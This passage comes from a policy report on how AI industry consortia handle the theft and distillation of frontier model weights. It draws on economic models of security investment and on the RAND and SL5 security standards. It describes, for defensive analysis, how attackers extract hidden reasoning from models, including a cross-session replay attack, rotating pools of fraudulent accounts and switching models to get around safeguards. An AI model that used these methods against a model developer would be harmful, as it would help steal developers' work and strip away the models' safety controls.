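An attempt to steal weights fits the definition of a threat. A member that detected one could tell the others who was behind it, how they got in and what technical traces they left. The agreement gives the six companies a confidential place to discuss weight theft, which CoSAI's public repositories do not.

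It is harder to tell whether members use the agreement to share information about weight theft. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance on prompts that could serve both legitimate and dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. It planned to try sharing with frontier companies outside the Forum and to circulate material too sensitive to release publicly. The report gave no example involving stolen weights, though a company that had caught an intruder would probably not want the Forum to publicize it.

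The agreement is a limited defence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes voluntary sharing of this kind from incident reporting, in which a company typically notifies an authority within a set time of an incident. A voluntary agreement does not oblige a member to tell five competitors that someone has copied its weights, and the member would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

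### The director's testimony to Congress

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified on 4 June 2026 before the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) focuses mainly on cyberattacks that use AI. He argued that models' hacking skills had followed a steady trend and should not have surprised anyone. He said that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had already used AI agents throughout their operations, and that fairly unskilled criminals were selling ransomware written by AI. He worried most about small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, because automation makes it worthwhile to attack targets that skilled hackers used to ignore.

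His other main concern was distillation, which he said made all these threats worse. Foreign rivals could use it to speed up their own AI, and state-linked groups could then use the results against the United States. When a company openly released a distilled model, criminals got the capabilities without the safeguards. He told the subcommittee that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would fail without a parallel effort against distillation.

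Meserole did not mention the theft of weights, although his argument about distillation applies to it with more force. A distilled model only approximates the original, whereas a thief with the weights has all of the original's abilities and can train away much of its tendency to refuse. The occasion partly explains the omission, since the subcommittee wanted to hear about infrastructure and the head of a trade body is unlikely to volunteer his members' weaknesses. However, he spent a whole section on distillation despite both considerations.

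He also claimed that the novelty of frontier capabilities "does not demand novel security practices". He said many of the important controls are basic to all cybersecurity, such as layered defences, penetration testing (hiring people to attack one's own systems), access controls and continuous monitoring. He cited the Forum's 2024 brief in support, but in it the Forum wrote that securing frontier systems takes "a blend of existing and novel security approaches".

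The claim is reasonable for the lower security levels, where RAND mostly asks for ordinary good practice, but wrong for SL5, which calls for some measures that nobody had developed when RAND wrote. The claim also suggests another reason the Forum says little about weight theft. If its members believe that existing security manuals already cover the problem, they will see little point in writing a new one.

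He said an agent is most dangerous when it has access to private data, reads content from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world, so for riskier uses no agent should have all three abilities at once. He was thinking of a company's private data in general, but the rule would also suit a research agent that can read a developer's weights. Under it, such an agent should not also be free to browse the web and send files out.

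### How rivals came to cooperate against distillation

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that rivalled American ones at reasoning. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether DeepSeek had improperly extracted large amounts of data from OpenAI's models. For about the next year, American developers mostly acted separately. Anthropic, for instance, barred Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude.

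On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a congressional committee a letter accusing DeepSeek of free-riding on American models, and Google reported a rise in attempts to extract its models' abilities. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and the Frontier Model Forum published *Adversarial Distillation*.

The brief is mostly about chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers usually hide it from customers because it shows the steps as well as the result, which makes it useful training material. The Forum describes three ways to extract it. Attackers can ask for the reasoning directly while setting hard problems, submit draft reasoning for the model to improve, or have the model grade answers and explain the grades. They also collect ordinary questions and answers in bulk, or train their own model until a separate program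 can no longer distinguish its answers from the original's. Each of these methods has innocent uses, so the attacks are hard to spot. The Forum referred only to "malicious actors" and did not name a country or company.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Its account, which Hindustan Times carried at length in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The companies wanted to detect distillation sooner, identify who was behind it and block them. One source said US officials estimated that distillation cost American labs billions of dollars in profit a year,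 a figure that nobody can check. Doubts about antitrust law limited what the companies would share, and Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that a proposed bill would help.

The Forum's update on information sharing, published seven weeks before the Bloomberg report, did not mention distillation. Either the work started after the update or the Forum chose to leave it out. Its members could likewise be sharing information about weight theft without outsiders knowing.

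Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, gives the best idea of the scale. Anthropic attributes distillation campaigns against Claude to seven laboratories in China and gives the total number of exchanges (one request and the model's reply) for five of them. The daily averages below divide each total by the number of days in the period, assuming the campaign ran throughout.

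| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The numbers are Anthropic's own, and it has a commercial interest in the dispute, but its account is detailed. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another. Moonshot extracted Claude's hidden reasoning with what Anthropic calls a cross-session replay attack. Claude's replies carry a code that lets Anthropic's systems look up the hidden reasoning later in the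 conversation. Moonshot saved the code, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text.

These cases make it fairly clear why rivals would want to pool information. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's networks also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so identifying one network can expose several of its customers. Attackers also move to easier targets. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model. If Anthropic improves only its own defences, some attacks will shift to its competitors, and attacks on them can shift to Anthropic.

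Cooperation has not solved the problem. Chinese laboratories also buy records of users' conversations with American models, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that these purchases are hard to stop because the users were legitimate. China rejects the accusations and has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back the Chinese AI industry.

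### Why distillation and not weight theft

A foreign government would probably gain more from a frontier model's weights than from an imitation of the model, so it is odd that the only known joint campaign is against imitation.

One reason is that distillation is easier to detect. Attackers have to send requests to the developer's own servers, where the developer can count them, while an intelligence service copying weights would try to leave no trace. Distillation is also less embarrassing to report. The company is complaining of fraud by its customers, and a large number of requests can even make the product look admired by competitors. A company that reports stolen weights admits that it failed to protect its most valuable asset.

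Distillation and state theft also harm different parties. Distillation produces rival products, many of which anyone can download and run, and these take customers from the developer. An intelligence service that stole a model for its own operations would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. The developer might lose no sales, and the harm would fall on the service's targets. The developer could lose customers if the state passed the weights to its own companies, but it might not find out that this had happened.

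American developers have also presented distillation as a matter of national security and want the government's help against it. A public campaign about weight theft, by contrast, would probably lead Congress to ask how well the developers guard their weights, and perhaps to regulate them.

The idea that the industry was silent because firms had no established practice to write down now looks weaker, because they had none against distillation in early 2025 either. Attacks forced each of them to develop one, and they then began to pool what they had learned. Secrecy also looks weaker as an explanation, though less so. Anthropic published attackers' methods, including some that had worked, along with several of its own countermeasures, so developers will publish sensitive details when they see a benefit. But a company can more safely describe an attack method it is already blocking than the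 layout of defences it still relies on.

The strongest alternative explanation is a division of labour between firms and governments. The attackers in Anthropic's report are companies posing as customers, and only the developer can see what its customers do. Firms could sensibly deal with those attackers themselves and leave foreign intelligence services to the government. But security companies routinely exchange information about state hacking groups, and the Forum's agreement would let its members do the same. The distillation case therefore supports the explanation based on incentives more than the alternatives, but it doesn't rule out that firms are deferring to governments.

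### Guidance for companies that use AI

Two older security organisations write mainly for companies that build or buy AI products. One, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), is a non-profit whose volunteers write free guidance for software developers. Its generative AI project is best known for a list of the ten main risks in applications built on large language models.

"Model Theft" came tenth in the first version of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, published in 2023. OWASP defined it as unauthorised access to models and their removal by malicious actors or "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled and patient attackers, many of them working for states. The entry covered both copying a model's weights and imitating the model, and it mentioned insiders. This is one of the few industry lists to put weight theft and state attackers together.

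The 2025 edition has no separate entry for model theft. OWASP moved part of the subject into "Unbounded Consumption", an entry on excessive use of a model that mostly covers attackers who overload a service or run up its owner's bills. Copying a model through its interface fits there because it takes many requests. The new entry keeps a few of the old defences, such as access controls and a central inventory of models, but weight theft is now a minor part of another risk. The membership idea would predict this change, because OWASP's readers are mostly people who build applications on models they rent or download. They have few weights worth stealing and worry more about unexpected bills.

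The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security standards for cloud computing, published its AI Controls Matrix in 2025. The matrix has 243 control objectives in 18 areas, which companies can use to check their own security or their suppliers'. Model theft is one of the nine kinds of threat it covers. As in most general-purpose catalogues, the controls are the same whether a company expects an attack by criminals or by an intelligence service. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all joined the alliance's AI safety initiative when it began in 2023, but here too the group did not produce guidance on states.

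### The Open Secure AI Alliance

In July 2026 NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance during a dispute over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies had just signed a letter supporting such models. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not.

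Fewer frontier developers joined the alliance than signed the letter. The alliance began with nearly 40 companies, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* noted that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were not among them. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* now lists more than 120. Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI (which makes the Grok models) and the French developer Mistral are members, but Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta still have not joined.

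The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes the alliance's purpose as making open models and the software around them safer to build and use. Much of the alliance's work will be finding, fixing and disclosing flaws in AI products. Members have contributed a system for giving agents verifiable identities, tools that search code for exploitable bugs, and Safetensors, a weight file format that cannot carry hidden programs. Like signing, Safetensors protects whoever downloads a model.

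Weight theft is hardly an issue for developers that give their weights away, as several members do. NVIDIA contributes open models, and SpaceXAI plans to release Grok's weights. NVIDIA also argues that closed weights do not stop determined attackers from getting powerful AI. Its main example is the attack on the model hub Hugging Face in July 2026. Closed AI tools refused to help analyse the intrusion because they could not tell defenders from attackers, so Hugging Face did the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open model run on its own machines.

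GLM is made by Zhipu, one of the laboratories that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude. Anthropic therefore sees GLM as a competitor built partly on Claude, while NVIDIA, which sells chips across the industry, sees it as a useful defensive tool. A consortium that included both companies would struggle to agree that keeping weights secret is important, let alone how to do it.

### What a handful of cases can prove

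The five bodies fit the idea that members write about their own problems, but they are weak evidence for it. Only one consists entirely of frontier developers, and it also differs from CoSAI in its size, its private channel and its focus on catastrophic risk, any of which could have shaped what it published. The bodies also aren't independent of each other. Microsoft belongs to CoSAI, the Forum and NVIDIA's alliance, and CoSAI's founders promised not to duplicate the Forum's work, so CoSAI may have been silent partly because the Forum existed.

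Public documents are also a weak guide to the Frontier Model Forum's work because it shares some material only among its members. According to its *AI-Cyber Workstream*, it has experts review anything on AI and cyber threats before publication. The comparison cannot show how often members discuss state attackers, or whether anyone proposed guidance and was overruled.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies were planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. If it sets standards for guarding model weights, the argument that frontier developers lack the incentive to do so will look weaker.

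| Body | Members | Openness | Main products | Coverage of weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | More than 45 partners, few of them frontier developers | Public repositories; anyone can contribute | Papers on model signing, agents and risk | Short mentions at a basic level |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six frontier developers | Public briefs; private channel for members | Briefs and reports on testing, safety frameworks, and biological and cyber risks | Basic guidance in one 2024 brief; attempted theft falls within the private agreement |
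| OWASP generative AI project | Volunteers, mostly from application security | Open to anyone | Top 10 list of risks | Own entry in 2023; since the 2025 edition, a small part of another entry |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Cloud and security companies, individual professionals | Free publications | AI Controls Matrix | One of nine kinds of threat, with no grading by attacker |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | More than 120 companies, without Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI | Open tools; companies can ask to join | Security tools for software and agents | None at launch; NVIDIA argues against relying on closed weights |

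## What economic theory predicts about security consortia

The comparison of industry bodies fits the idea that members write about their own problems, but five cases are too few to prove it. Economic theory offers a separate check, because economists have worked out what self-interested firms would agree to do together, how much each would spend on security by itself, and when each would leave the work to others.

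### Formats and floors

A compatibility standard, such as a plug shape or a file format, lets separate products work together. Each firm gains more from it as more firms adopt it. If a single publisher signed its models in its own format, hardly any recipient would have the software to check the signature, so the publisher would gain almost nothing. Once the large model hubs support a format, every publisher has a reason to adopt it and keep using it, so the agreement needs little outside enforcement.

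The hard part is reaching agreement, and a joint body helps with that. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) describes a model by Farrell and Saloner in which two firms must choose between incompatible technologies. Committee talks are more likely than market competition to end in a good agreement, though they usually take longer, and combining the two tends to work better than either alone. Farrell later modelled the delay as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out for its own proposal because it would earn more if that proposal won. If so, a signature format should be one of the easier things to agree on, since nobody earns much from owning it.

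A minimum-quality standard sets a floor, such as how long a fire door must resist fire. A developer can meet such a standard alone. For example, it can limit who can read its weights, and the limits work just as well if its rivals have none. But the developer bears the full burden, including slower research, so even firms that have agreed on a standard are tempted to fall short of it, especially if outsiders can't tell.

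Outsiders usually can't tell how much a firm spends on security. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a paper the Bank of Canada published in 2024, models firms that invest to protect themselves and their clients from attack when clients cannot observe how much they invest. In the model, firms may try to signal their spending to attract clients, but they still spend too little. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum or by making firms, rather than clients, bear the losses from attacks. The problem is probably worse for weight theft. The clients in the paper suffer when an attack succeeds, so they at least look for signs of good security, whereas a chatbot's users lose nothing directly when a foreign state copies its weights.

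The distinction between formats and floors explains CoSAI's work on signing better than it explains the rest of its output. CoSAI's incident response framework and its papers on shared responsibility are advice that a company could follow even if no other company did. The make-up of CoSAI's membership explains them better than this distinction does.

### How much one firm should spend

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gave the standard answer to questions such as what minimum level of security a developer would choose for itself. Economists still use its model heavily, and researchers cited it more in 2025 than in any earlier year, according to the website Active Cyber (2026).

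The model has one firm with one body of information to protect. An attack comes with probability $t$, succeeds with probability $v$ if the firm does nothing more, and costs the firm $\lambda$ if it succeeds. Writing $L = t\lambda$, the expected loss is $vL$. If the firm spends $z$ on extra security, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from $v$ to $S(z,v)$, so the firm's net benefit is

$$[v - S(z,v)]\,L - z.$$

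Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens at the amount $z^*$ where

$$-\frac{\partial S}{\partial z}(z^*, v)\,L = 1.$$

The result depends on how quickly security spending reduces risk. Gordon and Loeb tried two families of functions,

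$$S_{I} = \frac{v}{(\alpha z + 1)^{\beta}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad S_{II} = v^{\alpha z + 1},$$

in which larger values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ mean more productive spending. For both they proved that

$$z^* < \frac{1}{e}\,vL \approx 0.37\,vL.$$

A firm should thus never spend more than about 37 per cent of what it expects to lose, and the best amount is often well below that. In the first family, the largest share worth spending is $\left(\frac{\beta}{\beta+1}\right)^{\beta+1}$. This is 25 per cent when $\beta = 1$ and about 30 per cent when $\beta = 2$, and it approaches 37 per cent only as $\beta$ becomes very large.

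Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a 50 per cent chance of losing its weights to a state and would itself lose $10 billion. Its expected loss is $5 billion, so the ceiling on its spending is about $1.8 billion. If the theft would cost society $50 billion in all, including the developer's share, the expected loss is $25 billion and the ceiling is about $9.2 billion. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016) describes this extension of the model, which adds the harm to outsiders to the firm's own loss.

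The model also gives the best amounts once one picks a function. The table uses the first family with $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.8$ per billion dollars, which is also invented.

| | Counting only the developer's loss | Counting society's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if a state takes the weights | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Ceiling on worthwhile spending | $1.8 billion | $9.2 billion |
| Best spending | $1.25 billion | $4.3 billion |
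| Chance of theft that remains | 25% | 11% |

Spending $4.3 billion instead of $1.25 billion would make society about $3.8 billion better off. But the developer would be worse off than if it had spent nothing on extra security, because its spending and remaining expected loss would total $5.5 billion, compared with an expected loss of $5 billion. Even good guidance from a consortium would not persuade a profit-seeking firm to spend that much. The US Council of Economic Advisers likewise concluded in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that underinvesting in security can be rational for a private firm when some of the harm falls on others.

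### Where the 37 per cent rule fails

Gordon, Loeb and Zhou report that later mathematicians extended the rule to a much larger set of functions, but that it has exceptions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found functions that meet all the original assumptions but justify spending up to half of the expected loss. When he dropped one technical condition, about how smoothly the returns to spending change, he found examples that justify spending close to 100 per cent of it.

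Willemson started from the idea that a firm can sometimes remove a threat completely for a fixed sum, and that each dollar towards that sum may be almost as useful as the last. Some measures for protecting weights may be like this. For instance, deleting a surplus copy of a model ends any risk of theft from that copy. These exceptions raise the ceilings for both the developer and society. But in Gordon and Loeb's model, the best amount to spend always rises with the size of the loss, so a firm that ignores the harm to others will still spend too little.

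Other assumptions matter more when the attacker is a state. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm already has a security department and can improve it in small steps. A large fixed cost changes the result, and if it is large enough, the firm should not invest at all. RAND's SL5 has costs of this kind, because an isolated network provides no isolation until it is complete. Gordon and Loeb's own example of perfect security, a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, is also unusable.

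They also say the model is not meant for national assets or potentially catastrophic losses. It assumes that the decision-maker cares only about average outcomes, but people facing an enormous loss will usually pay extra to avoid it. A government might well put frontier weights in either category, so the $9.2 billion above illustrates the gap between private and public interest and is not an estimate of what anyone should spend.

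Under their second family of functions, more surprisingly, the firm should spend most on information that is moderately vulnerable and nothing on information that is almost certain to leak. With $L$ at $400,000 and $\alpha$ at 0.00001, spending pays only when the chance of a successful attack is between roughly 10 and 70 per cent. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company that wants to sell one of its business units. So many people inside and outside the firm know about the plan that watching them all would cost a lot and barely help.

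A developer that believes a top-priority state operation would succeed whatever it did might sensibly spend its money on defending against criminals and ordinary insiders instead. Some of RAND's experts believed this about the strongest attackers. Silence about SL5 could therefore come from a cost calculation rather than indifference to the threat. From outside, this looks much the same as having no established practice to write down, because firms don't develop practices for defences they think aren't worth buying.

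### The case that developers have reason enough

However, weights are a developer's most valuable asset, and few companies keep so much of their value in one set of files. In Gordon and Loeb's model, the best amount of security spending rises with the potential loss. Theory therefore predicts that frontier developers will spend heavily on security whether or not a consortium tells them to.

The objection is right about theft by a competitor, or by a criminal who would publish the files, since either could destroy a large part of a developer's lead. It is weaker for quiet espionage, because the model measures the value of information by what the firm loses when someone else gets it, and a developer may lose few or no sales from a secret theft. Its other losses, such as those from a scandal or new regulation, depend on the theft becoming known.

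A strong private motive to protect weights doesn't give a firm a reason to write public guidance. A company that has paid for good defences seems to gain nothing by teaching them to its rivals. Members of a consortium may therefore guard their weights well even if the consortium says nothing about weight protection, so the objection makes the silence easier to explain.

### When rivals hold similar models

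A developer has one good reason to care how well its rivals guard their weights. If several developers hold models of similar ability, a state needs to steal from only one of them. The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyzes this kind of problem in computer security, comparing systems whose reliability depends on everyone's total effort, the best single effort, or the weakest.

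When the result depends on everyone's total effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, and everyone else free rides, enjoying the result without contributing. Writing guidance roughly fits this case because one good paper serves every reader. The firm that gains most from the paper has a reason to write it, and the others can wait. That may be part of why Google, which sells cloud services to companies nervous about AI, wrote a security framework for the whole industry and then gave it to CoSAI.

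Keeping a class of models away from a state is closer to the weakest-link case. Suppose developer $i$ gains $v_i$ if no state obtains such a model, and pays $c_i$ for each unit of protection $x_i$. The probability that the defence holds is $P(\min(x_1, \dots, x_n))$. Left to itself, each developer would choose the level at which

$$v_i\,P'(x) = c_i.$$

But no developer gains by protecting its weights better than the least protected developer does, because the state would steal from the weaker one instead. Protection is therefore no higher than the level that suits whichever developer benefits least from it relative to its cost.

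Take three developers, again with invented numbers. Each pays $1 billion per unit of protection, and $P(x) = 1 - e^{-x}$.

| Developer | Value it places on keeping such models from the state | Chance of success it would pay for | Effect on it of a 91% common minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | 95% | Gains $2.1 billion |
| B | $8 billion | 88% | Gains $0.3 billion |
| C | $4 billion | 75% | Loses $0.4 billion |

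Without an agreement, the three can expect at best a 75 per cent chance of success, with each spending about $1.4 billion. If they maximised their combined gain, each would spend about $2.4 billion and the chance would rise to 91 per cent. A and B would like a common minimum spend at that level, but C would be paying mostly for their benefit and would have a strong incentive to refuse or to cheat.

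A voluntary body can still help developers reach 75 per cent, which is only the best of many stable outcomes in Varian's model. If all three developers protected their weights badly, none would gain by improving alone, since the state would still have two easy targets. Varian notes that a legal standard of care helps the parties settle on the best outcome, and published guidance could do the same without legal force. Guidance can raise protection only to the level that C would accept. To go further, Varian would have a court set a standard of due care and make any party that fell short pay the others' losses, which a consortium has no power to do.

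A and B could also make protection cheaper for C by giving it free tools or lending it staff. Together they gain about six times what C loses, so they can easily afford to help. Shared work on securing software supply chains already does this to some extent.

Varian finds that when costs differ between firms, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more parties join, because a new one may have higher costs than all the rest. A developer outside the consortium can be the weakest link just as a member can. If it openly releases a model as capable as everyone else's, the others' defences no longer keep that level of capability from anyone.

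Real models aren't perfect substitutes, however. A state would prefer the best one, so the leading developer can't assume that an intruder will steal another developer's model instead. It also has commercial reasons to keep its weights private. The weakest-link argument therefore becomes weaker as one developer gets further ahead of the others.

Varian briefly considers attackers who adjust their effort, whereas Gordon and Loeb treat the threat as fixed. If defence costs the defender less than attack costs the attacker, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If defence costs relatively more, the defender has to spend all it can and the attacker keeps attacking. A state that will spend up to $1 billion on one operation, and that values the weights more than the developer would lose by their theft, probably puts the developer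 in the second position.

### Sharing information with competitors

Theory is fairly encouraging about whether rivals can also help one another by exchanging information about attacks. In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Gal-Or and Ghose modelled competing firms that decide how much to invest in security and how much to tell each other. They had in mind the information-sharing centres that the US government had encouraged in various industries. In their model, sharing and investment are "strategic complements", meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile, and sharing is worth more when the firms' products are close substitutes.

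Frontier models are close substitutes for many customers, so theory predicts that their developers gain a lot from sharing security information. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement and its members' work against distillation fit this prediction well. But the theory doesn't explain why these firms share what they know about theft by distillation and say little about state theft of model weights.

*Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, a Congressional Research Service report, lists several reasons a firm may not share information about attacks: it may fear breaking privacy or antitrust law, helping its competitors, or losing sales or share value when an attack becomes known, and rivals can take the information without giving anything back. Some of these reasons apply much less to distillation, which is less embarrassing to report than weight theft. Competitors can also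 act immediately on a list of the fraudulent accounts behind distillation, whereas a report on a break-in helps them less if their systems are built differently. A self-interested firm would therefore share the list readily but seldom share the report, or share it only in confidence.

### Choosing a friendly body

Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* models how the owner of an idea chooses an independent certifier to vouch for it. A strict certifier is less likely to approve, but its approval persuades more people. Owners of attractive technologies can therefore choose a friendly certifier and concede little to users, while owners of weaker ones need a strict certifier and have to make more concessions, such as cheaper licences.

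Chiao and colleagues tested this on nearly 60 standards bodies, mostly in computing, telecommunications and electronics. They scored each from zero to four on how far it favoured sponsors, the companies whose technology it considers. A body got one point each for being a special interest group, having only corporate members, deciding by simple majority, and being founded after 1995. Bodies that favoured sponsors more tended to demand fewer concessions from them (a correlation of −0.53). Bodies that required sponsors to license their patents free of charge averaged 0.6 on the scale, against 1.6 for the rest. Chiao and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is crude, and a correlation doesn't show why any one company chose as it did.

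On this scale of how far a body favours sponsors, CoSAI would get a point for its age and perhaps another because only sponsors vote on its board, but its open licences favour users, so it is a fairly ordinary industry body. The theory also bears on CoSAI's agenda. In Lerner and Tirole's model, sponsors go to a certifier because they want somebody to adopt something. Nobody outside a frontier developer adopts its methods of guarding weights, so the developer has no user to persuade and little reason to bring the subject to a standards body.

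A government deciding whether to regulate could be such an audience. Lerner and Tirole's reasoning suggests that developers who wanted to convince sceptical officials that their weights were safe would pick a strict outside judge, because officials would put little trust in approval from a body the developers ran themselves. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a standards body without government oversight, which would be a friendly certifier in this sense.

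Standards work can also give away secrets. Companies told Chiao and colleagues that even pointing out which of their published patents mattered to a standard helped rivals guess their plans. A developer that helped draft rules for SL4 would give similar hints, because other participants could tell from its objections which measures it lacked. Chiao and colleagues assume in their model that a company can't confide in a standards body without the information leaking, which is a fair assumption for a project that works in public repositories.

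### What this predicts about agendas, and what it leaves open

Together, these models predict that a broad consortium will start with shared formats and then write advice that its members' customers want, and that any minimum it recommends for weights will be one its least motivated member already accepts. They predict that a small group of frontier developers will do better, because each has something to lose from the others' weak defences, but that its guidance will also stop at a level that is inexpensive for every member. The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 brief, which sets out baseline practices, roughly fits this prediction. The models also predict that members could agree on a higher minimum if a large buyer insisted on protected weights or a law made developers pay for the harm from a theft, because either would raise developers' private losses.

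Economic theory does not determine how large the gap is between what developers spend on security and what they should spend. The gap depends on figures nobody has published, especially the developer's own loss from a secret theft and how much each extra dollar reduces the chance of such a theft. If that loss is large enough, developers may already be spending close to what society would want.

Theory also cannot cleanly separate the incentive explanation from the others. In Varian's total-effort case, the party with the most at stake does the work while the rest free ride. If that party is the government, firms that leave defence against foreign spies to it are both free riding and dividing labour, and the two differ only in whether the government does its part. Firms' reluctance to disclose likewise fits both the incentive explanation and the secrecy explanation, since a firm may keep quiet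 to protect its weights or to avoid embarrassment.

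## Is the defence of weights too sensitive to publish?

Publications by others offer a test of the secrecy explanation. If guidance on protecting weights helped thieves, we would expect think tanks, governments and the developers' own security staff to withhold it too.

### The case for silence

A state operation against a developer may take years, and the attackers will spend part of that time learning about the developer's defences. A document that describes those defences saves them some of this work and shows them what the developer has left undefended. If a developer published a paper that dealt convincingly with 30 of RAND's 38 attack vectors, an intelligence service would turn to the other eight.

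The people who know most about how states break into networks work for governments, or used to, and the law forbids them to describe much of what they know. Guidance written without their help may omit the most important attacks and leave readers believing that they are safe. Even with their help, it may be vague on the points that matter most.

Admitting weakness is also dangerous, because a developer that says which measures it lacks tells attackers where to strike and, if several developers hold similar models, which one to choose. Joint guidance has a milder version of this problem, because readers will wonder which members already follow each recommendation.

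The argument about planning applies less to the strongest attackers. An intelligence service with a thousand people and several years can recruit an employee and ask how the defences work, so a published description saves it less work than it would save a criminal gang. Secrecy about general methods therefore helps most against weaker attackers, whom ordinary, well-documented measures already hinder. Secrecy about one developer's current gaps is more valuable, because the developer can close a gap before a spy's report on it becomes useful.

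### RAND's list for SL3

In May 2024, RAND presented its benchmarks as the first public recommendations for defending weights against the most capable states. They were fairly general. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, expands the middle level into 262 controls, or individual protective measures. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible and are intended to protect against organised cybercrime and insiders. A developer could introduce them in stages over six to twelve months.

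RAND adapted the controls from NIST Special Publication 800-53, the public catalogue from which US government agencies choose protections for their systems. Most entries are short and general. One requires two people to approve the commands an organisation considers most sensitive, which for model weights would mean that no engineer could copy a model alone. Another lets a computer run only the programs on an approved list. The entry on insider threats calls for a team drawn from several departments. NIST suggests that the team use personnel records, because disgruntled behaviour and quarrels with colleagues often come before a crime, but warns that this raises privacy concerns and advises involving lawyers.

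An attacker would learn little from a list of such measures, since any state would expect a competent company to have them. RAND picked out the measures that matter for weights and adapted them. CoSAI's members had the same catalogue and could have done this themselves, so sensitivity is a poor explanation for their silence about SL3.

However, RAND had less to lose than a developer. It paid for the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts, and if the list helped a thief, the stolen weights would belong to someone else. Developers might reasonably be more cautious, so guidance that their own security staff helped to write is better evidence of what can safely be published, especially if it deals with states.

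### A public draft aimed at states

The SL5 Task Force has produced such guidance. It began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, to give American developers the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A developer that took up this option should then be able to reach SL5 within six months. In *Security*, a conference talk in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) described a group of around 40 people that she and her co-leader were "quietly running". *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the institute, puts the number at about 50, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip providers, data centre operators and government representatives.

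By March 2026 the technical side alone had 100 people. That month Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft standard for defending against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They thank 19 people, in a list they call unfinished. Four work for Anthropic, including Jason Clinton, who has presented CoSAI's work in public. The list also includes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, and Rob Joyce, who used to run cybersecurity at the National Security Agency. Three others formerly held senior security posts at Google or Google DeepMind. No one on the list currently works for Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon, and being listed doesn't imply agreement with everything in the draft.

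The draft is quite specific. Developers would keep their most capable models in "weight enclaves", sealed systems inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Staff would have to test and sign every program before it ran in an enclave, and nobody could write code interactively there. Experiments that AI models write and run would take place in the larger network, outside the enclaves. Each enclave would stay within one facility, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave the enclave. Larger transfers would require encrypted disks or similar media, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

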